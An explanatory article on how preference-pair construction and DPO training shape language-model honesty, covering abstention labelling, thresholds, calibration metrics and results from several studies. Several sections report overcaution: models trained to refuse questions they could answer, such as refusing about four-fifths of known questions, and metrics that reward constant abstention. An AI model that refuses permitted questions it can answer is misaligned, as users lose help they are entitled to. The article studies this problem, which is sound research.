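# How the choice of preference pairs shapes a language model's honesty

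## Preference pairs and what honesty means in these experiments

Chat assistants run on large language models, neural networks that produce text one short piece (a token) at a time. The network first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce good example responses. Preference training often follows. Each of its training examples is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training shifts the model towards the chosen response.

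A person, another model or a simple rule can pick the better response in a pair. In *Lecture 8* of a course on this stage of training, Lambert gives mathematics as an example where a rule works, because any correct solution is better than any incorrect one. Many experiments on honesty also use a rule, because a program can compare a trivia answer with a stored answer. The people who build the dataset therefore have a great deal of control over which responses are paired, and much of a model's later behaviour on questions it cannot answer results from that choice.

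### Five responses to one question

For example, the correct answer to "In which year did the Suez Canal open?" is 1869. A natural mistake is 1859, the year digging began.

| Kind of response | Wording |
|---|---|
| Confident and right | The Suez Canal opened in 1869. |
| Hedged and right | I think it opened in 1869, but I'm not certain. |
| Abstention | I don't know. |
| Hedged and wrong | I think it opened in 1859, but I'm not certain. |
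| Confident and wrong | The Suez Canal opened in 1859. |

A hedge gives an answer with lower stated confidence, while an abstention gives no answer because the model does not have one. Few people would dispute the top and bottom of this table, but the middle is debatable. Someone who can look up the date in ten seconds may well prefer a hedged guess to "I don't know", even if the guess turns out to be wrong.

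Five responses allow ten different pairs. Each pair records only which response won, not by how much or whether it was any good. A dataset made up only of pairs in which "I don't know" beats "The Suez Canal opened in 1859" contains no comparison that involves a hedge. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ranked a correct answer over "I don't know" when the model could answer the question, and "I don't know" over a wrong answer when it could not. Neither kind of pair compares a hedged answer with a confident one, so the pairs did not directly reward any hedging behavior the models showed afterwards.

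### From an order to a change in the model

The usual way to turn such orders into numbers is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen (winning) response and $y_l$ the rejected (losing) one. $P$ is the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If "I don't know" scores 1 and the confident wrong answer scores −1, the gap is 2 and the abstention should win about 88% of the time. Adding 100 to both scores would not change this probability, because it depends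 only on the gap.

A network that learns such scores from preference pairs is a reward model. In the older procedure, developers train a reward model first and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. For any given set of scores, they note, a formula gives the language model that best balances score against penalty:

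$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In this formula $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from that copy, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

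$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out when one score is subtracted from another. What remains is the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, for direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log g(y_w) - \beta \log g(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

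Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with adjustable weights $\theta$. The ratio $g(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ under that model divided by its probability under the reference model. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set, and logarithms are natural.

This example uses invented numbers. The chosen response is "I don't know", the rejected one is "The Suez Canal opened in 1859", and $\beta = 0.1$. The reference model gives the abstention a probability of 0.02 and the wrong answer 0.30. Before training, the model matches the reference model, so both logarithms are zero, $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training raises the abstention to 0.10 and cuts the wrong answer to 0.15. The abstention is now five times as likely as before and the wrong answer half as likely, so the bracket comes to $0.1 \times (\log 5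 - \log 0.5) = 0.230$ and the loss falls to 0.585. The wrong answer is still more likely than the abstention, 0.15 against 0.10, because DPO only measures how much each response's probability has changed from the reference model.

The loss can also fall to 0.585 while the model becomes less likely to abstain than it was before training. This happens if the probability of the abstention falls from 0.02 to 0.01 and that of the wrong answer falls from 0.30 to 0.015, because the ratio between the two changes is again ten to one. Nearly 0.3 of probability moves to responses outside the pair, which could include "I think it opened in 1859, but I'm not certain." In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe a general weakness of DPO: training can raise or lower the chosen response's probability, or raise the probabilities of both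 responses, as long as the chosen one gains relative to the rejected one. They add that a chosen response can be worse than what the model already produces. If chosen responses typically merit 8 out of 10 and the model's own typically merit 9, making the chosen ones more likely may do harm.

### What a model picks up from a pair

Each DPO step pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues show that both pushes have the same weight, which shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. For example, if "The Suez Canal opened in 1869" is chosen over "The Suez Canal opened in 1859", the pushes cancel exactly on the shared opening words, leaving a net push only on the year. Both sentences are equally confident, so the pair doesn't directly train the model to be more or less confident, though side effects are possible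 because the same weights produce every response. As a working rule, training may teach any feature that consistently differs between the chosen and rejected responses, whether or not the builder intended it, but not features they share.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this with an easily counted feature, bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, initially wrote an average of 5.9 per response. The researchers trained it with DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two. Afterwards it averaged 81.1 and made nearly every word a heading. Reversing the order lowered the average to 1.1, while pairs with three headings on each side left it almost unchanged at 6.1. SFT on the three-heading responses alone lowered it to 4.4, as one would expect if the model was imitating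 them. In the DPO runs, then, the one-heading difference caused the change, and the model extended it far beyond anything in the data.

Differences in quality had a much weaker effect in the same study. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own responses to those of its 3-billion-parameter sibling. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, but fell to 63.2 when they reversed the pairs. This difference in effect matters for honesty because "I'm not certain" is a surface feature, much like a heading, and is easier to learn to write than to use at the right time.

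Models also learn unplanned differences between the chosen and rejected responses. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, built a dataset in which the chosen response always came from one model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, and the rejected one always from a weaker model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. The Gemma responses used more emojis, among other stylistic differences, and models trained on the pairs adopted the style. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval fell from 15.3% to 8.2%. When both responses came from the model in training and a reward model picked the better one, the win rate rose to 25.7%. Huang and Goyal also used GPT-4o-mini to identify the most prominent differences between the responses in a sample of pairs, and between the model's outputs before and after training. The two sets of differences had similar distributions, both for relevant features such as helpfulness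 and for irrelevant ones such as tone.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that the two responses in a pair should differ as little as possible except in the intended way. "The Suez Canal opened in 1869" and a hedged version of it come close to this, but "I don't know" and a full sentence also differ in length and in whether they give a date. If "I don't know" appears only as the chosen response throughout a dataset, abstaining becomes the consistent difference, and a model can satisfy every pair by abstaining more on all questions, including those it could have answered. The dataset also needs pairs in which "I don't know" is the rejected response, so that the model can learn to abstain only when it doesn't know the answer.

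### What counts as honest

In ordinary speech, honesty depends on intent, and an honest person does not assert what they believe to be false. Experiments need a definition that a program can score. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) bases its definition on a line in the *Analects* of Confucius about saying that you know when you know, and that you don't when you don't. A response scores 1 if the question is known and the answer is right, or if the question is unknown and the model abstains. Any other response scores 0. Studies of this kind count a question as known if the model answers it correctly in at least a set share of repeated samples.

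If a model wrongly answers 1859 every time, the score treats the question as unknown to the model and penalizes it for not abstaining, even though a person with the same settled false belief would be mistaken but honest. Yang and colleagues accept this because researchers can check whether a model's answers are correct but can't reliably determine what it knows.

Other work also includes a model's confidence in the definition of honesty. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) treats calibration as one aspect of honesty, along with self-knowledge, and tests whether a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the many definitions under two headings, self-knowledge (recognising what one does and does not know) and self-expression (putting what one knows into words faithfully).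 For the experiments on preference pairs, a working definition is that an honest model answers what it knows, abstains on what it doesn't, and states confidence that matches its accuracy.

These parts of honesty can conflict. Suppose a model answers the Suez question correctly in four samples out of ten, and a question counts as known only if at least five are correct. Under the abstention rule, the model should say "I don't know". But "1869, though I'd give it only a 40% chance" would be well calibrated, and most users would find it more helpful. Yang and colleagues describe calibration as a finer-grained way of handling known questions, which leaves it unclear how to treat an openly uncertain guess at an unknown one. People building preference pairs have to settle that case themselves when they decide which responses a hedged answer should be preferred to.

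Assistants also decline requests for reasons unrelated to ignorance. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses "abstention" for declining on any of three grounds: the question has no clear answer, the model lacks the knowledge, or a reply would conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. Below, "abstention" means only declining for lack of knowledge. The distinction matters for honesty because a model that can explain how to make a poison but replies "I don't know" has said something untrue, even if declining was sensible.

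Inside the network, refusals from ignorance and refusals for safety are less clearly separated. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts: one that a model should decline for lack of knowledge, one that it should decline on safety or privacy grounds, and an answerable version of each. They recorded the internal activity of six models and measured the direction in which it moved from the answerable prompt to the refused one. At the layer where the directions for ignorance and safety agreed most, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean identical. A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals also recognised refusals from ignorance with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on refusals from ignorance recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63%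 accuracy, not far above guessing. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports partly shared directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests.

So training on one kind of refusal could plausibly affect the other. Son and colleagues saw something similar. When they tuned models for safety first and knowledge second, general ability and correct answers to knowledge questions both dropped substantially, while the reverse order preserved them. However, their prompts about missing knowledge mostly concern fictional or nonexistent things, and a model may represent a forgotten date differently from a person who never existed.

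### Scoring a model on 100 questions

The invented results below cover 100 questions, of which 70 are known and 30 unknown. One model abstains selectively, another never abstains and a third always does. To keep the arithmetic simple, every answer to a known question is right and every answer to an unknown one is wrong.

| | Selective | Never abstains | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: right / abstained | 63 / 7 | 70 / 0 | 0 / 70 |
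| Unknown: wrong / abstained | 12 / 18 | 30 / 0 | 0 / 30 |
| Truthful rate | 81% | 70% | 30% |
| Abstention precision | 72% | undefined | 30% |
| Abstention recall | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Over-refusal rate | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Honesty score | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 32% | 100% | 0% |

The truthful rate, from Cheng and colleagues, is the number of right answers plus warranted abstentions, divided by the total number of questions, or (63 + 18) / 100. Right answers count even when the question is labelled unknown. The self-knowledge rate in *BeHonest* (2024) is similar but counts right answers only on known questions.

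Abstention precision is the share of the model's abstentions that were warranted, 18 of 25 in the example. Abstention recall is the share of questions warranting abstention on which the model abstained, 18 of 30. Wen and colleagues also count wrong answers to known questions as missed abstentions, but the example has none. Over-refusal means abstaining on a question that the model would have answered correctly, here 7 of 70. Yang and colleagues measure it against the model's answers before honesty training. Their honesty score is the average of the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains and one minus the over-refusal rate.

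The hallucination rate follows the definition in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which divides wrong answers by all questions the model failed to answer correctly, including abstentions. This gives 12 of 37. Definitions of this rate vary. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave responses consistent with the facts on 38.8% of questions. The paper reports hallucination rates of 30.0% for Llama and 58.7% for Gemma, as shares of all questions. The models abstained on the rest, about 31% for Llama and under 3% for Gemma. Under the *AA-Omniscience* definition, the hallucination rates would be roughly 49% and 96%.

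A model that always abstains is useless, yet it has perfect recall and never hallucinates. Never abstaining gives a perfect over-refusal rate. Combined measures are harder to game, but some still score constant abstention too highly. Jackson and colleagues rank models by right answers minus wrong ones, and point out that a model that abstained on everything would score 0 and come fourth of the 36 they tested. The truthful rate has the same weakness when most of the questions are unknown to the model. Cheng and colleagues labelled 75.35% of one test set, Natural Questions, as unknown to their model, so answering "I don't know" every time would give a truthful rate of 75.35% on that set, above the 72.30% of their best trained model.

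Confidence needs measures of its own. Say that the selective model attaches a number to each of its 75 answers. It states 90% on 50 of them, of which 48 are right, and 60% on the other 25, of which 15 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

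$M$ is the number of groups, $|B_m|$ the number of answers in group $m$, $N$ the total number of answers, and acc and conf a group's accuracy and average confidence. Accuracy and confidence differ by 6 points in the confident group (96% against 90%) and match in the hesitant group, so ECE, where lower is better, is 50/75 × 0.06 = 0.04.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model always stated 84%, its overall accuracy, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help anyone choose which answers to trust. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures this separation. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. The selective model gets 0.80, and the model that always states 84% gets 0.50, which is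 chance level. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence in each answer and its correctness (1 or 0), reflects both calibration and separation. It is 0.108 for the selective model and 0.134 for the model that always states 84%, and lower is better, as with ECE.

All three numbers are calculated only from the answers a model gives, so they can change when the model abstains more or less often, even if its knowledge stays the same. If the selective model also abstained on the 25 questions it answered hesitantly, ECE would worsen from 0.04 to 0.06 and AUROC would drop from 0.80 to 0.50, but the Brier score would improve from 0.108 to 0.042.

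## Deciding which questions the model can answer

A refusal pair contrasts "I don't know" with an attempt to answer, and which response should be preferred depends on whether the model knows the answer. Researchers estimate this from the model's behaviour, and if they are wrong, the pair rewards the wrong response.

### Ten samples and a threshold

Cheng and colleagues worked with TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with stored correct answers, or gold answers. Their model was Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. They labelled each question in three steps:

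1. They sampled ten responses from the model, with enough randomness (a temperature of 1.0) for the responses to differ.
2. They counted a response as correct if a gold answer appeared anywhere in its text.
3. They compared the share of correct responses with a threshold. At or above the threshold, the question counted as known, and one of the model's own correct responses became the training answer. Below it, the question counted as unknown, and the training answer was a fixed sentence saying that the question lay beyond the model's knowledge.

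The main experiments use a threshold of 1.0, so a question counts as known only if all ten responses are correct. Of the 11,313 test questions, 45.05% meet this threshold and 54.95% count as unknown. If the model gets a question right nine times in ten, the question counts as unknown and a refusal to answer it is scored as truthful. Refusing is therefore a safer way to score than answering, which would be correct only about 90% of the time.

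The strict threshold may label many questions as unknown that the model usually gets right. Yang and colleagues report that the same model correctly answers 69.07% of their TriviaQA test questions when it responds once, without random sampling. That is 24 points higher than the share the strict threshold labels as known, though the two percentages are not strictly comparable because Yang and colleagues added a check by ChatGPT to their grading.

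Cheng and colleagues also repeated supervised fine-tuning with lower thresholds. At higher thresholds, the trained model gave fewer right answers and more warranted abstentions, and its truthful rate was higher. They conclude that a high threshold makes a model more truthful and a low one makes it more helpful. But part of the increase in the truthful rate is arithmetic. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the model always gets 40 right, gets 20 right half the time and never gets the other 40 right. Suppose also that training works perfectly, so that the model answers exactly the questions labelled known.

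| Threshold | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 90% |
| 1.0 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100% |

The truthful rate rises by ten points, but the model is no better at distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it can't. It gives ten fewer wrong answers, but also ten fewer right ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which the truthful rate doesn't measure.

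Cheng and colleagues report that DPO with a small SFT term added to the loss gave a truthful rate of 72.39% at a threshold of 0.5 and 77.89% at 1.0. Without that term, the rate was higher at 0.5 (74.28%) than at 1.0 (66.14%). They attribute the drop at 1.0 to the model's trouble reproducing the refusal sentence, which their scoring program looks for to identify refusals.

Yang and colleagues went to the other extreme and set the threshold at 0.1, counting a question as known if the model answered it correctly at least once in ten tries. Their 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model then abstained on 47.7% of the questions it could not answer and over-refused on 9.9% of those it could. Raising the threshold increased both rates. They also tried a version without a threshold, in which each question appears ten times in the training data, once for each sampled response, with a refusal replacing every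 wrong answer. The abstention rate rose to 67.7%, the over-refusal rate to 15.9%, and the honesty score from 68.9% to 75.9%, although this version also had ten times as many training examples.

Cheng and colleagues postponed the choice of threshold until after training. They combined the datasets from all ten thresholds, added one consisting entirely of refusals, and put a confidence level in front of each question to show which dataset it came from. Users can then make the trained model more or less cautious by changing the confidence level. At the most cautious setting used for known questions, the model's truthful rate was 75.91%, compared with 74.75% for ordinary SFT at a threshold of 1.0.

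### Labels from another model

Sampling ten responses to tens of thousands of questions takes a lot of computing, so it would be convenient to label a dataset once and reuse the labels for other models. Cheng and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made for two other models of about the same size, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat. These runs used SFT, but refusal pairs depend on the same labels. All figures are shares of the whole test set.

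| Source of labels | Right answers | Warranted abstentions | Unwarranted abstentions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat itself | 28.57% | 46.19% | 19.24% | 6.00% |
| Mistral | 18.35% | 50.65% | 27.68% | 3.31% |
| Baichuan | 8.85% | 53.07% | 36.37% | 1.71% |

With Baichuan's labels, the model refused about four-fifths of the questions it knew the answers to, compared with 43% with its own labels. Cheng and colleagues conclude that each model needs its own dataset. However, the borrowed datasets also contained more refusals, which would make a model more cautious even if every label were right for it. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of using another model's labels from the effect of including more refusals.

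In the table, the model attempted 35% of the questions when trained on its own labels, 22% with Mistral's and 11% with Baichuan's. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 83%, 85% and 84%, respectively. If the borrowed labels had only made the model more cautious, it should have kept the answers it was surest of, and its accuracy should have risen as it attempted fewer questions. Accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the mismatch between the borrowed labels and what the model knows also did some damage. A direct test would be to train the model on its own labels, with the proportion of refusals raised to match the borrowed sets.

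A related experiment does hold the number of refusals fixed. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) broke long training answers into single checkable claims and tested which ones a small Qwen model already knew. They then built three SFT datasets that differed in which factual claims the answers kept. Each dataset had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They trained a model on each dataset and asked it for 500 short biographies.

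| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused | Claims supported by evidence, where the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

So the number of refusals in the data does not alone determine how often a model refuses. A likely explanation is that answers full of unfamiliar facts train the model to keep answering when it doesn't know, which works against the refusal examples. The comparison is imperfect because the answers with no known claims were also shorter, averaging 12.6 claims against 16.5.

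### Models that can look things up

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. The model can then answer from memory or from the passages, so a label based on memory alone is not enough to decide whether it should abstain.

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, test the model's memory and the retrieved passages separately. To test memory, they sample ten answers from the model without passages and require all ten to match the gold answer. To test the passages, they ask GPT-4o whether the three passages retrieved from Wikipedia contain or directly imply the answer. Llama-2-7B's test questions, across the three question sets, divide as follows:

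| Answer in memory | Answer in passages | Share of questions | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15.5% | Answer |
| Yes | No | 7.2% | Answer from memory |
| No | Yes | 43.6% | Answer from the passages |
| No | No | 33.6% | Abstain |

Labels based only on the model's memory would train it to abstain on the 43.6% of questions that it could answer from the passages but not from memory. Labels based only on the passages would train it to abstain on the 7.2% that it could answer from memory but not from the passages. When Sun and colleagues trained models on each kind of label, keeping the other settings the same, the models trained on memory-only labels did worse.

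| Labels based on | Overall accuracy | Answerable questions answered correctly | Abstention recall | Abstention precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and passages | 64.1% | 63.7% | 65.0% | 61.7% |
| Passages only | 58.9% | 49.4% | 77.3% | 54.7% |
| Memory only | 45.8% | 32.6% | 71.1% | 49.0% |

Overall accuracy here behaves much like the truthful rate. Models trained on either of the simpler sets of labels refused more of the questions they should refuse, but also refused many they could have answered. The model trained on memory-only labels correctly answered only 23.1% of the questions whose answers were in the passages alone, compared with 52.8% for the model trained on two-source labels. The scoring also uses the two-source labels, which favours the model trained on them, but this is a reasonable standard for a user who wants an answer whenever the system has one.

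The memory threshold in this scheme is so strict that a question the model gets right nine times in ten still counts as one to refuse if the passages don't help. For such questions, Sun and colleagues rank "I don't know" above even the correct answer, because they think rewarding unsupported answers may encourage guessing.

### Questions about images

A model that answers questions about pictures can fail because it hasn't learned a fact or because it misreads the picture. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to remove the second cause before labelling anything. They used a stronger model, Qwen2.5-VL, to select questions with a clear image and a precise answer that required knowledge beyond reading text or naming visible objects. This helps, but the weaker model may still misread an image that the stronger one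 classed as clear.

They then sampled ten answers per question from LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts images and text, and set the threshold at 0.7. The dataset has 20,000 training questions and 3,000 test questions, and about 60% of them are known. The preference pairs follow Cheng and colleagues' pattern. For an unknown question, the rejected response is the model's most confident wrong answer.

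With a prompt that permitted "I don't know" and gave two examples, contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, worked best. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's truthful rate from 57.9% to 67.3%. Warranted abstentions rose from 12.4% to 24.5% of all questions, while right answers fell from 45.5% to 42.8%. Without the prompt, SFT had the highest truthful rate, 67.1%, but cut right answers from 45.8% to 34.4%. DPO raised right answers to 51.9% but produced warranted abstentions on only 5.5% of questions, although 40% called for one.

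Song and colleagues also forced the model to produce the refusal sentence and measured the sentence's average log-probability. Before training, it was 0.08 higher on unknown questions than on known ones, and after training it was 0.13 higher. They take this as proof that the model has learned its own limits, but refusing also became more likely on known questions, so the increase is weaker evidence than they claim.

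For a test on medical images, the researchers assumed the model lacked the expertise to answer reliably and counted every refusal as truthful. The model trained with CPO scored 93.9%. A model that refused everything would have scored 100%, so the test measures willingness to refuse and is weak evidence of whether the model can tell what it knows. Their test on science questions is more informative because they repeated the ten-sample labelling and used equal numbers of known and unknown questions. On that test, the best method raised the truthful rate from 56.1% to 63.8%.

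### Errors from string matching

Checking whether the gold answer appears in a response takes little work, and Cheng and colleagues justify it by citing roughly 90% agreement with human graders on TriviaQA and over 80% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), the study they cite, compares this string matching with human grading for five systems. String matching underestimated the systems' accuracy by 0 to 4.7 points on TriviaQA and by 5.1 to 19.6 points on Natural Questions.

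A program that checks responses against a gold answer usually errs by rejecting valid answers in an unexpected form. For example, it may reject "Britain" if the gold answer is "United Kingdom". *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) traces most failures of exact matching to such variations. A program that only looks for the gold answer somewhere in the response can also accept a bad answer, such as one that gives both 1859 and 1869 as the year the Suez Canal opened, because it contains the correct year, 1869.

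String matching mostly undercounts right answers, so it tends to label known questions as unknown and add unwarranted refusals to the training data. A threshold of 1.0 makes this worse, because a single missed match is enough to change the label. A language model can do the comparison instead. Sun and colleagues tested both methods on 100 sets of retrieved passages against the majority view of three people. GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 93% of the sets, and answer matching on 76%.

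### What repeated sampling misses

Even with perfect grading, ten samples give only a rough estimate of the model's accuracy on a question. If the model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, it has about a 60% chance of getting all ten samples right, so a threshold of 1.0 would mark that question as unknown about 40% of the time. At a threshold of 0.7, a question the model answers correctly 60% of the time still passes 38% of the time. Very low thresholds also pass questions the model is only guessing at, since a model that picks at random between yes and no will almost certainly be right at least once in ten attempts, which is enough for a threshold of 0.1.

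The result also depends on how researchers ask the questions. Cheng and colleagues found that their Llama-2 model could answer 45.05% of the TriviaQA test questions and 24.65% of those from Natural Questions. Sun and colleagues used the same number of test questions from each set, the same threshold and a Llama-2 model of the same size, but their counts work out to 29.5% and 6.8%. The model version, the prompt and the sampling settings could all have contributed. Yang and colleagues note that rewording a question can make a model fail where it otherwise answers correctly.

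Becker and colleagues address the problem of wording by testing each claim with five different questions. A stronger model writes the questions, and the model under test answers each one twice. The stronger model then judges whether each answer supports or contradicts the claim. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradictory one. By this test, 79.4% of the factual claims in the small Qwen model's training data counted as known.

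Becker and colleagues compared this method with two that take fewer resources by removing the supposedly unknown claims from the training answers. Evidence supported 56.2% of the claims in biographies written by the model trained with this method, compared with 36.0% after ordinary SFT. The figure was 45.1% for a method that judges claims by the probability the model assigns to them, and 34.0% for training on the model's own answers as if it knew everything it wrote. Much of the gain came with extra caution, since the best model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies and produced about half as many supported claims in total as the ordinary one. However, they report that the refusals almost always concerned people or things about which the ordinary model made up facts.

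Some knowledge never shows up in samples. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the list and ranked the answers with a simple classifier, which they had trained to judge from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. For 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it.

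When a model has stored a fact but fails to recall it, labeling the question "unknown" is still useful, because a user who asks it will get a wrong answer. The label may be harder to learn from, however, if the network's internal activity resembles its activity for facts it can recall. A better way of retrieving the stored fact would also help the user more than a refusal.

Labels can also go out of date, because they describe the model before training, and training may change what it can recall. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) tests refusals in the finished model. The model can first decline a question, then gets the same question again with a prompt that forces an answer. A correct second answer suggests that the refusal was unnecessary, although the model may have made a lucky guess.

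## Refusals paired with wrong answers

Once each question has a label, the pairs are easy to build. If the model doesn't know when the Suez Canal opened, the chosen response is "I don't know" and the rejected one is the model's own wrong answer, "1859". If the model does know, the chosen response is "1869" and the rejected one is "I don't know".

### What each half teaches

With pairs on unknown questions alone, a model can simply refuse everything. With pairs on known questions alone, it need never refuse.

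A small calculation shows why the halves need each other. Suppose training can only do one crude thing, which is to raise the log-odds of refusing over answering by the same amount $b$ on every question. With unknown questions alone, the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta b)$, which keeps falling as $b$ grows, so training always has a reason to push towards more refusal. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the average loss becomes

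$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(\beta b) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\beta b)$$

This is smallest at $b = 0$, where it equals 0.693, the loss before training, so a uniform shift towards refusing or answering no longer helps. The loss falls only if the model becomes more likely to refuse unknown questions relative to known ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising the log-odds of refusal by 5 on unknown questions and lowering them by 5 on known ones reduces the loss to 0.474. To do this on questions outside the training data, the model needs some internal signal that separates questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

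Wen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the literature. They write that preference training can reduce the excess refusals that SFT causes, but may still produce too many if the preference data favour abstention.

### Early results on trivia

Cheng and colleagues first ran SFT on half of their labelled TriviaQA questions, which taught Llama-2-7b-chat the refusal sentence. They then sampled several responses from this model to each question in the other half and built both kinds of pair from them, so the rejected errors were ones the model itself had made before DPO. For comparison, one model had SFT on the whole dataset, and another had no further training, only a prompt telling it to reply "I don't know" when it didn't know.

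The table also includes two methods that use a reward model trained on the same pairs. All figures are percentages of the test set.

| Method | TriviaQA: right answers | TriviaQA: warranted abstentions | TriviaQA: truthful rate | Natural Questions: right answers | Natural Questions: warranted abstentions | Natural Questions: truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 | 19.75 | 41.72 | 61.47 |
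| SFT | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 | 15.93 | 53.99 | 69.92 |
| DPO | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 | 20.91 | 45.60 | 66.51 |
| Best of ten | 38.37 | 40.59 | 78.96 | 20.55 | 47.40 | 67.95 |
| PPO | 35.90 | 40.57 | 76.47 | 23.13 | 42.08 | 65.21 |

On TriviaQA, SFT produced the most warranted abstentions of these methods, but its rate of right answers was almost nine points lower than prompting's. Compared with SFT, DPO raised the rate of right answers by 10.7 points, to slightly above prompting's, and lowered the rate of warranted abstentions by 7.6 points, so the truthful rate rose by about three points.

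One likely reason for SFT's excess caution is that the refusal is a single fixed sentence, while answers vary. If a model gives the refusal a probability of 40% and splits the other 60% evenly among four dates, the refusal is its most likely response. Cheng and colleagues tested the SFT model with greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step and so tends to turn moderate doubt into a refusal. SFT has no rejected responses, so on known questions it makes the refusal less likely only indirectly, by making the correct answer more likely. DPO lowers the refusal's probability directly, because the refusal is the rejected response in the half of the pairs built from known questions.

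DPO raised the truthful rate, but it also made the model attempt more questions labelled unknown. These attempts made up 8.8% of the test set after SFT and 16.4% after DPO. Some of them were right, because the labels are so strict. A user for whom a wrong answer is much worse than a refusal might still prefer the SFT model.

### Why the order reverses on Natural Questions

On Natural Questions, which none of the models had trained on, SFT's truthful rate was 3.4 points higher than DPO's. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to preference training encouraging the model to answer more questions. But preference training also had that effect on TriviaQA, where it helped.

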